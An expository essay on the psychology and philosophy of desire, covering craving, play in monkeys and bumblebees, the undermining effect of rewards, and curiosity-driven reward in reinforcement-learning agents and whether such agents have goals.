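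Learning theorists can also explain how craving outgrows pleasure. With juice, the prediction error shrinks to zero once the monkey expects the juice. David Redish proposed in 2004 that a drug which raises dopamine chemically produces a positive error every time, however well the addict expects it. If the drug forces the error to be at least 2 and the correction is half the error, each dose raises the drug's value by at least 1. The salt experiment shows that learning is not the only way for a cue to become attractive, but it did not test addiction, to which both processes could contribute.

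The philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge argue that addicts can crave a drug they neither like nor see any good in. Matthen doubts that such a craving is a full desire. He holds that a desire gives a person a reason to act, and on some accounts a reason has to present its goal as good. On those accounts, someone who sees nothing good in a drug could not offer "I want it" as a reason for taking it, just as radioman could not justify turning on another radio.

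Craving seems much closer to ordinary desire than radioman's disposition does. An addict who cannot buy the drug in one place tries another, borrows money, makes excuses and keeps thinking about it. The addict pursues one result by different means, guided by beliefs about how to get the drug. A drug can also appear good to someone who believes that it isn't, which is all that Stampe and Oddie require. If it does not even appear good, their theory implies that the craving isn't a desire. But that is at least as much a reason to doubt the theory as to deny that the craving is a desire, because people can want things that they have no good reason to want.

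If Holton and Berridge are right, craving is also a counterexample to psychological hedonism, because an addict can want a drug without wanting it as a means to pleasure. A hedonist will probably answer that the addict wants relief from withdrawal, and many addicts do take drugs for that reason. But *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes patients who crave their dopamine medication even when they have none of the movement problems it treats. The hedonist could say that these patients want relief from the craving itself, but then the craving for the drug must exist before there is anything to relieve.

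## Monkeys, bees and people who act without a reward

Animals and people do many things that bring them no food, money or other separate reward. Kittens chase leaves, and people do crosswords. The leading theories of motivation in the first half of the twentieth century could not easily explain this behavior.

Behaviourists explained what an animal does by the rewards and punishments that had followed similar behaviour in the past. Drive theory, which Clark Hull set out in 1943, added an account of what makes something a reward. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, describe it as tracing rewards to the body's needs for food, water, sex and freedom from pain. An unmet need produces a drive, such as hunger. Anything that reduces the drive brings the body back toward balance and strengthens the behaviour that came just before. In a simplified version of Hull's theory,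 the drive also supplies the energy to act:

tendency to act = habit strength × drive

If a rat's habit of pressing a lever has a strength of 5 and its hunger is 3, its tendency to press is 5 times 3, or 15. After a good meal its hunger is 0, so its tendency to press is also 0. An animal with no unmet needs should therefore do nothing. Balleine's rats, which did not press more when they became hungry, later counted against this formula, but the theory had already lost most of its support for a different reason.

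### A latch with nothing behind it

In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys worked on a simple mechanical puzzle placed in their cages, and became good at it, without any reward. To open the puzzle, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover, which had nothing under it. When the experimenters then put food inside, the monkeys did worse. Ryan and colleagues cite another study of primates from the same year in which an outside reward disrupted this kind of activity.

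The disruption is the less convincing half of the result. A monkey that knows there is a raisin under the cover may tug at the cover before pulling out the pin, and so make more mistakes out of impatience without losing interest in latches. But drive theory could not easily explain why the monkeys had opened the empty puzzle, or why, as Henry Nissen had found in 1930, rats put up with electric shocks to reach an unfamiliar place.

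A drive theorist could say that monkeys like handling things because doing so has led to food before. The psychologists Myers and Miller tested a similar idea in 1954. They looked for a drive that rats had learned through hunger, found none, and concluded that exploring had itself motivated the rats to learn. Harlow instead proposed a new drive, a "manipulation drive". Physiologists can measure the shortage behind hunger, but the only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things. If theorists can add a drive for anything an animal does, no behavior could ever prove drive theory wrong, and the theory explains very little.

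Robert White proposed an alternative in 1959. He argued that animals are born with a tendency to play and explore, and that while they do so they are motivated by a need to have an effect on their surroundings. He called this *effectance motivation*, and its result is competence. A baby who shakes a rattle, hears the noise and shakes it again is satisfying this need, although her body wasn't short of anything.

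White's proposal leaves open exactly what Harlow's monkeys wanted. A monkey that wanted the latch to be open should be just as content to find it open already, while a monkey that wanted to *open* latches should prefer to find it closed. Only the second would be intrinsically motivated in the psychologist's sense. The ordinary outcome devaluation test is hard to apply here because there is no separate outcome to spoil.

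### Bumblebees and wooden balls

In 2017 Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London trained bumblebees to roll balls for a reward. Between experiments, the researchers left some balls in the tunnel from the nest to the food. They noticed that bees often walked over the balls and rolled them, even though there was plenty of room to go around. *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether the bees were doing this for its own sake.

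Researchers tagged 45 bees and gave them access to a small arena for three hours a day over 18 days. A clear path led through the arena to unlimited sugar solution and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls, each 15 millimetres wide, lay on one side of the path, and nine more were stuck to the floor on the other. The researchers counted a roll only if a bee approached a ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds. The bees rolled balls 910 times in all, and one bee did so 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two sides about equally often (118 times for the loose balls and 99 for the fixed ones). Afterwards, they entered the side with loose balls 1,467 times and the other side 952 times.

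The researchers considered whether the bees were rolling balls to find food, clear a path or mate. The bees were probably not looking for food, because they never extended their tongues toward the balls or bit them, and most continued to roll balls on later days, after they had found the feeders. They were probably not clearing a path either, because they rolled balls in all directions, including onto the path, and often kept going after they had reached a wall. The males were probably not trying to mate with the balls, because they rolled them 330 times without showing their genitalia, and all 16 mating attempts that the researchers saw were with female bees.

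In another experiment, 42 bees spent two days passing through a yellow chamber and a blue chamber on their way to food. The researchers swapped the chambers every 20 minutes. Half the bees found balls only in the yellow chamber, and the other half only in the blue one. Each bee then chose between the two chambers, both now without balls. Bees tended to choose the colour of the chamber that had held balls (p = 0.026), although they also favoured yellow overall.

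This is fairly good evidence that bees found something about the balls rewarding. It is weaker evidence that they liked rolling them, because the other chamber was empty and bees may prefer chambers with objects in them. The comparison between loose and fixed balls in the first experiment makes this less likely, but a ball that moves is also more novel than a fixed one. A third chamber with fixed balls would have helped test whether the presence of objects was enough to attract the bees.

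Whether the bees were playing depends partly on what counts as play. Galpayage Dona and colleagues use five criteria from the biologist Gordon Burghardt. Play has no immediate use, is voluntary or rewarding in itself, and looks different from useful behaviour. Animals repeat it, but not in the fixed way that a caged bear paces, and they start it when they are not under stress. Ball rolling seems to meet all five. Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and followed varied tracks, and the bees had plenty of food. Ball rolling also peaked early in life, as play does in many mammals. In a separate experiment, bees at most three days old at the start rolled an average of 11 balls each, while bees over ten days old rolled 4.

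Queen Mary University of London's *First ever study shows bumble bees play* said that the set-up had removed any notion of a purpose beyond play. The scientific paper is more cautious. It allows that the bees may have rolled balls because they had too little to do in captivity, and it leaves open whether wild bees do anything similar. Bekoff (2022), in *Bumble Bees Play With Balls and May Even Enjoy It*, asks whether an activity that counts as play in mammals must also be play, and fun, in bees. Burghardt's criteria can't show whether it is fun, because a bee could meet all of them without feeling anything. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that rolling balls has real hedonic value for bees. But choosing a colour is closer to Berridge's measures of "wanting" than of "liking", and nobody in this study looked for a bee's equivalent of a rat licking its paws.

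The bees fit the learning theory of desire better than the peas in Gagliano's tubes, which got light whatever they did. A bee had to roll a ball to find out what rolling was like, and after that it went back to the loose balls more often. If a reward signal caused this change, Dretske and Schroeder have some reason to say that bees want to roll balls, even if they feel little or nothing.

### What happens when people get paid

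In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Edward Deci left open whether intrinsic motivation is innate or learned, and asked how money affects it. Most psychologists at the time would have predicted that paying people for an activity adds to their motivation, and that when the payment stops, they do the activity as much as they did before being paid. Deci suspected that they would do it less. He drew on Richard de Charms, who had argued that people enjoy feeling like the origin of their actions and dislike feeling like a pawn.

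Deci had 24 students work on Soma, a puzzle whose blocks fit together to match pictures. Each student came to three sessions on different days. Halfway through the first and third sessions, the experimenter left for eight minutes on a pretext and told the student to do anything they liked. The room contained magazines as well as more puzzles. Someone secretly timed how long the student spent on the puzzles. In the second session, half the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved, and in the third they learned that the money had run out. The students who had never been paid spent a little less free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, but those who had been paid spent much less.

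Deci then repeated the experiment with praise instead of money. Students who heard that they were doing very well stayed interested, while the others lost some interest. He also tested payment at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers got 50 cents a headline for three weeks and another team got nothing. The unpaid team kept getting faster, but the paid team hardly improved after the payments stopped.

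These experiments were too small to show much by themselves. The main result of the first was only marginally significant, and the newspaper experiment compared just two teams, which could have differed for other reasons. Ryan and colleagues, who support Deci's view, say that a top journal would probably not publish the paper today. They credit it for the free-choice period, which became the standard way to measure intrinsic motivation. But this measure only records how long someone keeps doing something without pay, so Quinn's radioman would wrongly count as having a passion for radios.

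Lepper, Greene and Nisbett published a similar experiment with young children in 1973. They chose drawing because the children already liked it. One group agreed to draw to win a "good player" award. A second group got the award as a surprise after drawing, and a third group drew and got nothing. Some days later, the researchers put out the drawing materials during free play. The children who had drawn to win the award spent less time drawing than the children who had got nothing. The surprise award had no such effect.

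Psychologists call this the *undermining effect*. The children in the surprise group also drew, got an award and got no award the next time, so neither the award nor its later absence can be the whole explanation. The difference seems to be that the first group drew in order to get the award. Lepper and Greene later found that having an adult watch could also reduce children's interest, which suggests that the important thing is feeling controlled. An expected reward also seems not to reduce interest if the child hardly notices it.

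The effect may extend to helping others. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that, nearly 90% of the time, toddlers of about 20 months helped an adult who had dropped an object or could not reach one. Whenever they helped after that, some toddlers got a cube that worked a jingling toy, some got thanks and praise, and some got no response. The toddlers who had earned cubes later helped less than the others. The study does not show whether toddlers help because they enjoy it or because they want the adult to have the object. Psychologists would call only the first intrinsic motivation, but the reward could weaken either.

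### Two readings of the same experiments

By the 1990s there were around a hundred experiments on the undermining effect, and psychologists disagreed about what they showed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results statistically. They concluded that the effect was minimal and made little difference to how schools should use rewards, according to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*. In 1996 Robert Eisenberger and Cameron called the effect a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) analysed 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* and reached the opposite conclusion. They said the earlier analysis had used some wrong numbers and put some experiments in the wrong category.

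How researchers group rewards matters in this dispute because different kinds have opposite effects. Suppose that paying students reduces the time they later spend on a puzzle by 60 seconds, and praising them increases it by 50. The average is a loss of 5 seconds, so someone may conclude that rewards do nothing. In the analysis by Deci and colleagues, tangible rewards that people expected to get for doing the task reduced intrinsic motivation more than unexpected rewards or praise did. Rewards for doing a task *well* are harder to classify, because they both control people and give them evidence that they are good at something. In *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, Ryan, Mims and Koestner reported that such rewards had sometimes raised and sometimes lowered motivation compared with rewards for just doing the task. From a study of 96 students, they concluded that the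 effect depends on whether the controlling or the informative side is more noticeable.

Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron published a reply to the 1999 analysis the same year, although Ryan and colleagues say that nobody seriously challenged it. Both sides were reviewing a literature they had helped to write. The undermining effect is probably real when rewards are expected and tangible and people already enjoy the task. It is not a reason to think that payment in general destroys interest, since much of what people are paid to do never interested them.

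Kou Murayama and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain in 2010. People in a scanner played a game they enjoyed, trying to stop a stopwatch at the right moment. Half knew they would earn money for each success. The others unexpectedly received a similar sum afterwards. Those who had played for money then spent less of their free time on the game than the others. In a second session, when nobody could earn money, they also showed less activity in the midbrain and striatum, which are parts of the brain's reward system.

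In the first session, success activated the reward system even in the people who expected no money. They were acting without a separate reward, but winning itself seems to have been a reward in the technical sense. If so, a learning theorist can say that they wanted to win.

The experiment fits Deci's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. If a win feels worth 2 and the money is worth 5, a player who gets used to the money comes to expect 7. A win alone then falls short by 5, so the brain may respond less to it, whether or not the player felt controlled. The players knew there would be no more money, but knowing this might not immediately change what they had learned to expect. If this explanation is right, interest should recover as people play without pay and their expectations fall.

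### Needs and other people's goals

Deci and Richard Ryan developed these ideas into *self-determination theory*, which holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Competence is feeling that one is effective and has chances to use one's abilities. Autonomy is feeling that one is the source of one's actions, or that they are in line with one's values. Relatedness is feeling connected to other people, caring for them and being cared for. Payment can harm intrinsic motivation by making people feel less autonomous, and praise can help it by making them feel more competent.

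Ryan and colleagues say that people suffer when the three needs go unmet, and compare them to the bodily needs in drive theory. Their theory is partly drive theory with a longer list of needs, but an important difference is that the activity itself meets the need. Eating ends hunger wherever the food came from, but nobody gets a feeling of competence from a crossword someone else filled in.

But a person doing a crossword wants to find a seven-letter word for a kind of boat. She probably isn't thinking about competence, and would find the puzzle less absorbing if she were. The need for competence may make the puzzle rewarding without being what she wants, which is how Butlin sees hunger. This also makes the theory hard to test, because a psychologist can nearly always describe an enjoyable activity as a source of competence, autonomy or relatedness. The theory is strongest when it predicts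 that two similar rewards will have different effects, as it did with money and praise.

Most of what people do is not fun, so the theory also has to explain how they come to pursue goals that others set for them. Teachers in particular cannot rely on their pupils finding everything interesting. Deci and Ryan (1987) point out that an intentional action may express a person's own choice or result from pressure. Ryan and Deci therefore distinguish an outside goal that a person feels pushed into from one the person endorses and takes up willingly.

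They call the change from one to the other *internalisation*. A boy may practise the piano only because his parents will take away his phone if he doesn't. Later, he may practise because he would feel guilty if he skipped a day. This pressure comes from inside him, but he still feels it as pressure. If he comes to think that playing well is important, he practises willingly even on days when scales bore him. Finally, this value may fit with the other things he cares about, so that he sees being a musician as part of who he is. According to the theory, children internalise more when the people around them meet their three needs. Parents who explain why practice matters and leave the boy some choice should therefore do better than parents who threaten him. A study of children aged four to six gives this a little support, since those who could choose which vegetable to eat ate more than those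 who could not.

But internalisation does not have to produce an intrinsic desire. Ryan and Deci call the boy's motivation extrinsic even at the last stage, because he practises for the sake of something else. If he could play beautifully without practising, he might give up scales. The theory explains how people come to pursue a goal wholeheartedly, which is different from explaining how they come to want something for its own sake.

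### Where new intrinsic desires come from

Michael Smith thinks that people can acquire intrinsic desires by reasoning. Suppose a woman comes to believe that if she were fully rational, she would want to give money to people in poor countries. According to Smith, this belief tends to make her want to give, and to want it for its own sake. Hume, by contrast, thought that people can use their beliefs to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place.

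People do seem to change their desires by thinking about what it would be rational to want. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the new desire may not be intrinsic. The woman may already have wanted to be rational, or moral, and now sees giving money as a way of being so. Giving would then be an example of being moral, whereas buying a ticket is only a means to seeing a film. Philosophers call a desire like hers a *realizer* desire. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by introspection. Changing her mind about what is rational, to see whether she still wants to give, would not help. If she is rational, she should lose the desire on Smith's account as well as on the realizer account, because the belief that supported it has gone.

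On Timothy Schroeder's account, people can come to want something for its own sake without reasoning. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. The baby may realise that its mother is useful and so want her as a means. Even if it doesn't, reward-based learning will gradually make the baby want her presence for its own sake. The same process could explain how a girl whose father takes her to hockey games comes to care about the Columbus Blue Jackets.

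Only this account offers a detailed mechanism, and that mechanism exists in animals that cannot reason about what a rational animal would want. But it may not correctly explain love for a mother. In Harlow's later experiments, infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered figure even when a bare wire figure supplied their milk. If the desire for a mother came mainly from food, they should have preferred the wire figure. Schroeder could reply that babies also want soft contact from birth, and that the cloth figure provided more of it.

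The undermining effect is a greater difficulty for the idea that association with a reward makes an activity desirable. If that were right, children who won an award for drawing should have come to like drawing more. Those who had been promised the award drew less afterward, while those who got it as a surprise did not. Both groups got the same award for drawing, so the difference must come from how the children understood it or what they expected. An associationist can answer that praise does have the predicted effect, and Eisenberger has argued that rewarding people for trying hard makes effort more rewarding to them. So association is probably one source of new intrinsic desires, but a simple associationist theory wrongly predicts the result of the drawing experiment.

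Psychological hedonists avoid the problem because they think people never acquire new intrinsic desires and only learn what gives them pleasure. On this view, the girl wants the Blue Jackets to win only because she has discovered that she enjoys it when they do. The view fits intrinsic motivation well, since psychologists usually explain such motivation by interest and enjoyment. A hedonist can also say that the children stopped drawing because the award had made it less fun.

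An old reply to the hedonist, going back to Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century, is that many pleasures depend on a prior desire. Someone who does not care which team wins gets no pleasure from a Blue Jackets victory. The fan enjoys it because she wanted it, so her desire for pleasure cannot explain why she wanted it. This argument works less well for crosswords, where the pleasure of fitting words together may well come first and lead to the desire to finish the grid. The hedonist could say that the fan, as a girl, first enjoyed the noise, the ice and her father's company, and wanted the team to win so that she could have more of them. Her desire may have started that way, but if she still wants them to win thirty years later, in a season when she can watch none of their games and expects never to hear the results, it is hard to see what pleasure she is after.

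### Why evolution would make animals curious

None of these accounts explains why the first playful monkey bothered with a latch. White thought the tendency was innate and useful, and Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest more specifically that rolling balls may give bees practice in handling objects. Bees have to learn to handle flowers to get at the nectar, and they get faster with experience. The bees rolled balls most at three to seven days old, and the parts of a bumblebee's brain that process sensory information and form memories change most readily in the first week of adult life. Play in young rodents and cats also peaks when their brains are especially easy to change.

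Curiosity may have to be a motive of its own because the benefits of exploring often come much later, if at all. An animal that learns from rewards mostly repeats what has just been rewarded, so it would stop exploring long before it became useful. A young bee presumably cannot foresee that it will need to handle flowers next week. But if evolution makes exploring rewarding in itself, the animal will explore without knowing why it is useful.

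This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The bees did not get faster at rolling balls, and nobody has yet tested whether bees that roll more balls are better at handling flowers later. It could be a coincidence that bees play at the age when their brains change most.

Even if the story is true, it does not explain why exploring should feel like anything. A fixed rule that made young bees grab round objects for a few days would also give them practice, much like the rule that protects a sea slug's eggs. The story also does not explain why people are curious about so many things that have never helped anyone survive, such as prime numbers or the private lives of dead kings. An evolutionist can say that a general interest in learning was useful on average, and that interest in prime numbers is a by-product. But that requires some account of what makes one thing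 more interesting than another. Natural selection alone does not supply this account, and anyone who wants to build a curious machine has to write it down as a formula.

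## Reinforcement-learning agents that are given curiosity

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step it receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, picks an action and gets a number as its reward. Over time it adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward in total. This works well when rewards come often, but in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of locked doors and deadly traps, they can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million.

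Designers therefore add a second reward for exploring:

total reward = task reward + intrinsic reward

The task reward might be the game score. The program itself computes the intrinsic reward from how new or surprising a situation is. "Intrinsic" here only means that the reward does not depend on the task, so giving an agent intrinsic reward is not the same as giving it an intrinsic desire.

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has been in a situation. If the reward is 1 divided by the number of visits, a first visit earns 1, a second 0.5 and a tenth 0.1. But counting visits is little use when the agent sees pictures, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice, so almost everything counts as new.

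### Surprise, progress and the noisy television

Jürgen Schmidhuber published two other formulas in 1991. The first rewards an agent for errors in predicting what will happen next. (The dopamine signal is an error in predicting reward specifically.) The agent can predict what it will see in a familiar corridor, so it gets no reward there and moves on to places it does not know. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails when something is truly random. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next picture, so it gets more reward by staying there than by exploring. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

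Schmidhuber's second formula rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which the error falls:

intrinsic reward = earlier error − present error

| What the agent watches | Earlier error | Present error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor it knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new room | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, an agent rewarded for error prefers the static to the new room, while rewarding progress reverses that preference. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the idea as progress in compressing data, and claimed that it explains essential aspects of beauty, science, music and jokes. In practice, it was difficult to measure how much each experience had improved the agent's predictions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*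 that there was still no computationally feasible way to do this.

Pathak and his team went back to rewarding errors but changed what the agent had to predict. They gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will be, and it has no need to, because the leaves neither affect it nor respond to it. Their method filters out such things in four steps:

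1. A neural network condenses each screen into a short list of numbers, its features.
2. A second network looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess gives the features no reason to include the leaves, which would not help.
3. A third network predicts the next features from the present ones and the action.
4. The intrinsic reward is half the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, times a constant.

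If the network predicts the features (3, 1) and they turn out to be (3, 3), the squared distance is 4, and with a constant of 1 the reward is half that, or 2. An agent of this kind got through a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

The filter fails when the agent can affect something but not predict it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), which Pathak co-wrote, put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel by taking a certain kind of action. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The study also had two curious agents play each other at the video game *Pong*, and they learned to keep rallies going.

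Burda and his colleagues gave the agent a prediction task with no randomness, so in principle it can always learn the right answers. A neural network with random connections that never change turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same screen. The second network's error is low on screens like those it has often seen and high on new ones, so it can serve as the intrinsic reward. However, a television showing static keeps producing new screens, so the reward fades only if the second network learns to handle static in general.

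The researchers combined this reward with the game score and compared the agent's average final score in *Montezuma's Revenge* with those of two other agents:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the game score only | 2,497 |
| Agent also rewarded for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 |
| Agent also rewarded for errors in predicting the fixed network | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

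To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten the average human at this game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one run an agent visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. The agent that scored 400 had run into a version of the noisy-television problem. The game sometimes repeated the last button press at random, so near the edge of a room the agent could not predict whether it was about to cross into the next one. As a result, it went back and forth between two rooms.

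The successful agent was still bad at planning far ahead. The first level has six doors and only four keys, and each key works once. To finish, a player has to leave two easy doors shut and save the keys for the last two doors. Opening the easy doors brought an immediate reward, and the agent rarely tried anything else.

Researchers still use the noisy television to test new methods. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 900 squares, half of which show random pictures that an agent cannot learn to predict. Its reward is a version of learning progress designed to be practical to compute. The paper compares this reward with both of Schmidhuber's formulas, counting and the fixed random network. It tests the random network twice, once on the agent's position and once on the pictures, because a picture can be new even when the place is familiar.

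### Letting a search choose the reward

In all these programs a person decided that the agent should be curious and wrote the formula. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, left that decision to a search that plays the part of evolution. They first define *fitness*, the measure of how well a whole life went. They then give an agent a candidate reward function, put it in a randomly chosen environment, let it learn for a lifetime and record its fitness. After repeating this in many environments, they have the candidate's average fitness. The best reward function is the one with the highest average:

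best reward function = the candidate that maximises expected fitness across environments

The agent learns only from its rewards, not from its fitness. The hungry-thirsty example shows that the best reward function need not be the obvious one, which copies fitness.

An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ between environments. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

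The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When a hungry agent drinks, its reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01, a gain of 0.04 at every step until it is thirsty again. That takes ten steps on average, so a drink is worth about 0.4 even if the agent eats nothing. With a reward function that copies fitness, a drink brings no immediate gain, and the agent has to discover that drinking makes eating possible. (The bottom row matters less, because the agent is seldom fed.)

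Every reward function that beat the best fitness-copying function penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, and 0.04 worked best. Some functions made agents avoid thirst so strongly that they ate too rarely. So the search produced something like a liking for water, although water had no direct effect on fitness.

Singh and his co-authors class this as an extrinsic reward, like food. Something closer to curiosity appeared in their second experiment, in which the food was inside two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and grab the food at the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did during that time could raise its fitness until food appeared. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box rewarding, by giving a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise.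 Agents with this reward kept opening empty boxes, much as Harlow's monkeys kept opening a latch with nothing behind it, and were ready to take the food when it appeared. Agents whose reward matched fitness had to start learning about the boxes at that point.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can't see a worm until it reaches it, and whenever it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the agent had not done lately in that place. The second reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last did it there, so an action last done 2 steps ago gave 0.5 and one last done 100 steps ago gave 0.99. The best mixture weighted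 eating at 0.147 and variety at 0.989. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, agents with this mixture ate 409 worms on average. Agents that acted at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they kept predicting worms where they had found them before.

The researchers chose how fast the boxes closed so that the agent would benefit from running between them. They also chose what the reward could depend on, including whether a box was open and how recently the agent had done something. The search found only how much weight to give each of these factors, so it is an overstatement to say that curiosity emerged from nothing. The result is still informative, because the search could have given variety a weight of zero.

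The results support the idea that evolution made exploring rewarding because its benefits come late. They also suggest that animals need such rewards because their lives are short and they see only part of their surroundings. An agent with unlimited time and a perfect way of learning could manage with fitness as its only reward. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels similarly concluded that a person who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about the number of her descendants, but that people without that understanding do better if they also care about food and sex.

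Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Eating is more closely linked to reproductive success than play is. This sensibly explains why both are rewarding, but it changes the psychologists' distinction, which is about whether a person does something for a separate reward. Someone who eats a peach purely because she enjoys it is intrinsically motivated, however useful eating was to her ancestors.

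### What training has to do with goals

Whether any of these agents wants anything depends first on whether it has goals of its own. For Butlin, goals separate the reward-trained programs he counts as agents from programs trained on correct answers, such as AlexNet, which learned to label photographs. During training, AlexNet labelled each photograph and then used the correct label to adjust its connections. Its label did not affect which photograph came next, so it could not learn to choose a label for the sake of what would follow.

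A program that plays Atari games can learn to take actions that bring no immediate reward because they lead to reward later. Suppose that opening a door earns 10 points, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Once the program has learned the value of opening the door, it assigns a value of 9 to picking up the key one step earlier, and 8.1 to climbing the ladder to the key. It then climbs the ladder because climbing has led to points. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and it is his test for having a goal.

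The test separates goals from selected functions. Training gave some of AlexNet's connections the function of detecting pandas, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. But neither a heart nor AlexNet learns to act for the sake of later results, so on Butlin's account neither has a goal.

Some of the consequences are surprising. Suppose a second program learns to copy every move of the Atari player from a list of correct moves. The two play identically, but only the Atari player has a goal, because only its training took account of where each move led. It keeps that goal even if its makers stop it from learning. A program that plans with a finished model supplied by a programmer has no goal either, because it has learned nothing. Anyone who thinks that desires are dispositions to act will find it hard to accept that only one of two programs with the same dispositions has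 a goal. Millikan and Papineau have less reason to object, since their theory also makes desire depend on history.

Butlin applied the same reasoning to language models in 2022. He argued that a model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts has no goals, because its predictions during training do not affect what text it gets next. By the same standard, later training that rewards a model for the result of a long series of actions could give it goals.

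Butlin's goals are not yet desires, and he says that he is not describing goal-directed action in the psychologist's sense. The outcome devaluation test shows the difference. In an imagined example, two agents have learned to press a lever that opens the way to a room with a pellet worth 5. An experimenter then puts each agent directly in that room, where the pellet is now worth −5, and afterwards returns the agent to the lever. The first agent stores only a value for each action. It has not pressed the lever since the pellet changed, so its stored value for pressing is unchanged and it presses again. The second agent separately stores where each action leads and what each place is worth, so it works out that pressing now leads to −5 and stops pressing.

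The second agent does what Adams and Dickinson's rats did when they pressed the lever less for pellets that had made them ill. It searches ahead, and *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also by Butlin, argues that agents that do this act for reasons. Its reason not to press comes from combining what it has learned about the lever with what it has learned about the pellet.

Like the first agent, the agent that beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* does not plan with a model of the game. Singh's worm-hunting agent does plan with a model, so the case that it wants worms is stronger. A chess program that searches ahead using only rules that people wrote would also pass the devaluation test, although it has no goals by Butlin's standard. Devaluation is the better test of whether an agent is pursuing a result now, while Butlin's is about how the agent came to pursue it.

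### Wanting something other than the reward

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives a reason to doubt that a curious agent that plans wants its intrinsic reward. Such an agent can't look up its reward function and has to learn from experience what tends to be rewarding. When a reward is larger than expected, the learning process uses this prediction error to make whatever the agent was considering at the time more desirable. A child who eats sweets therefore comes to want sweets. Later she may learn that sweets cause certain signals in her brain, but by then the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to make her want the signals.

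If that is right, reward shapes an agent's desires but is not what the agent desires, and knowing the reward formula does not tell us what the agent wants. Burda's agent shows how much reward and desire can differ. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or walked between laser gates. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations stayed rewarding because they were rare in its experience. If this agent wants anything, it could be danger, new screens or a large error in the second network. All three usually occur together, so we cannot tell which it wants by watching it play.

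An agent that keeps watching static on the noisy television has stopped learning, so it can hardly be watching because it wants to learn. People also enjoy unpredictable things, such as roulette, but someone who wants to understand the world gets bored of static. Agents rewarded for learning progress come closer to curiosity in this ordinary sense.

This is a problem for theories that identify desire with reward. Arpaly and Schroeder would presumably say that the agent wants whatever its learning process treats as a reward, even if the agent never plans to get it. Pober's version, based on expected reward, fits a planning agent better because it allows the agent to want sweets while the reward function responds to something else.

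### Whose goal is it?

Another objection is that the reward belongs to the designer, so any goal does too. Dretske even claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because learning is what makes something intelligent and being built by somebody is what makes it artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske himself discussed artificial networks that learn. People do not choose their reward functions either. Evolution made sugar rewarding, but a child's desire for sweets is still the child's own. The designers also did not choose everything the agent does, since nobody at OpenAI, where Burda worked, decided that it should dance with skulls.

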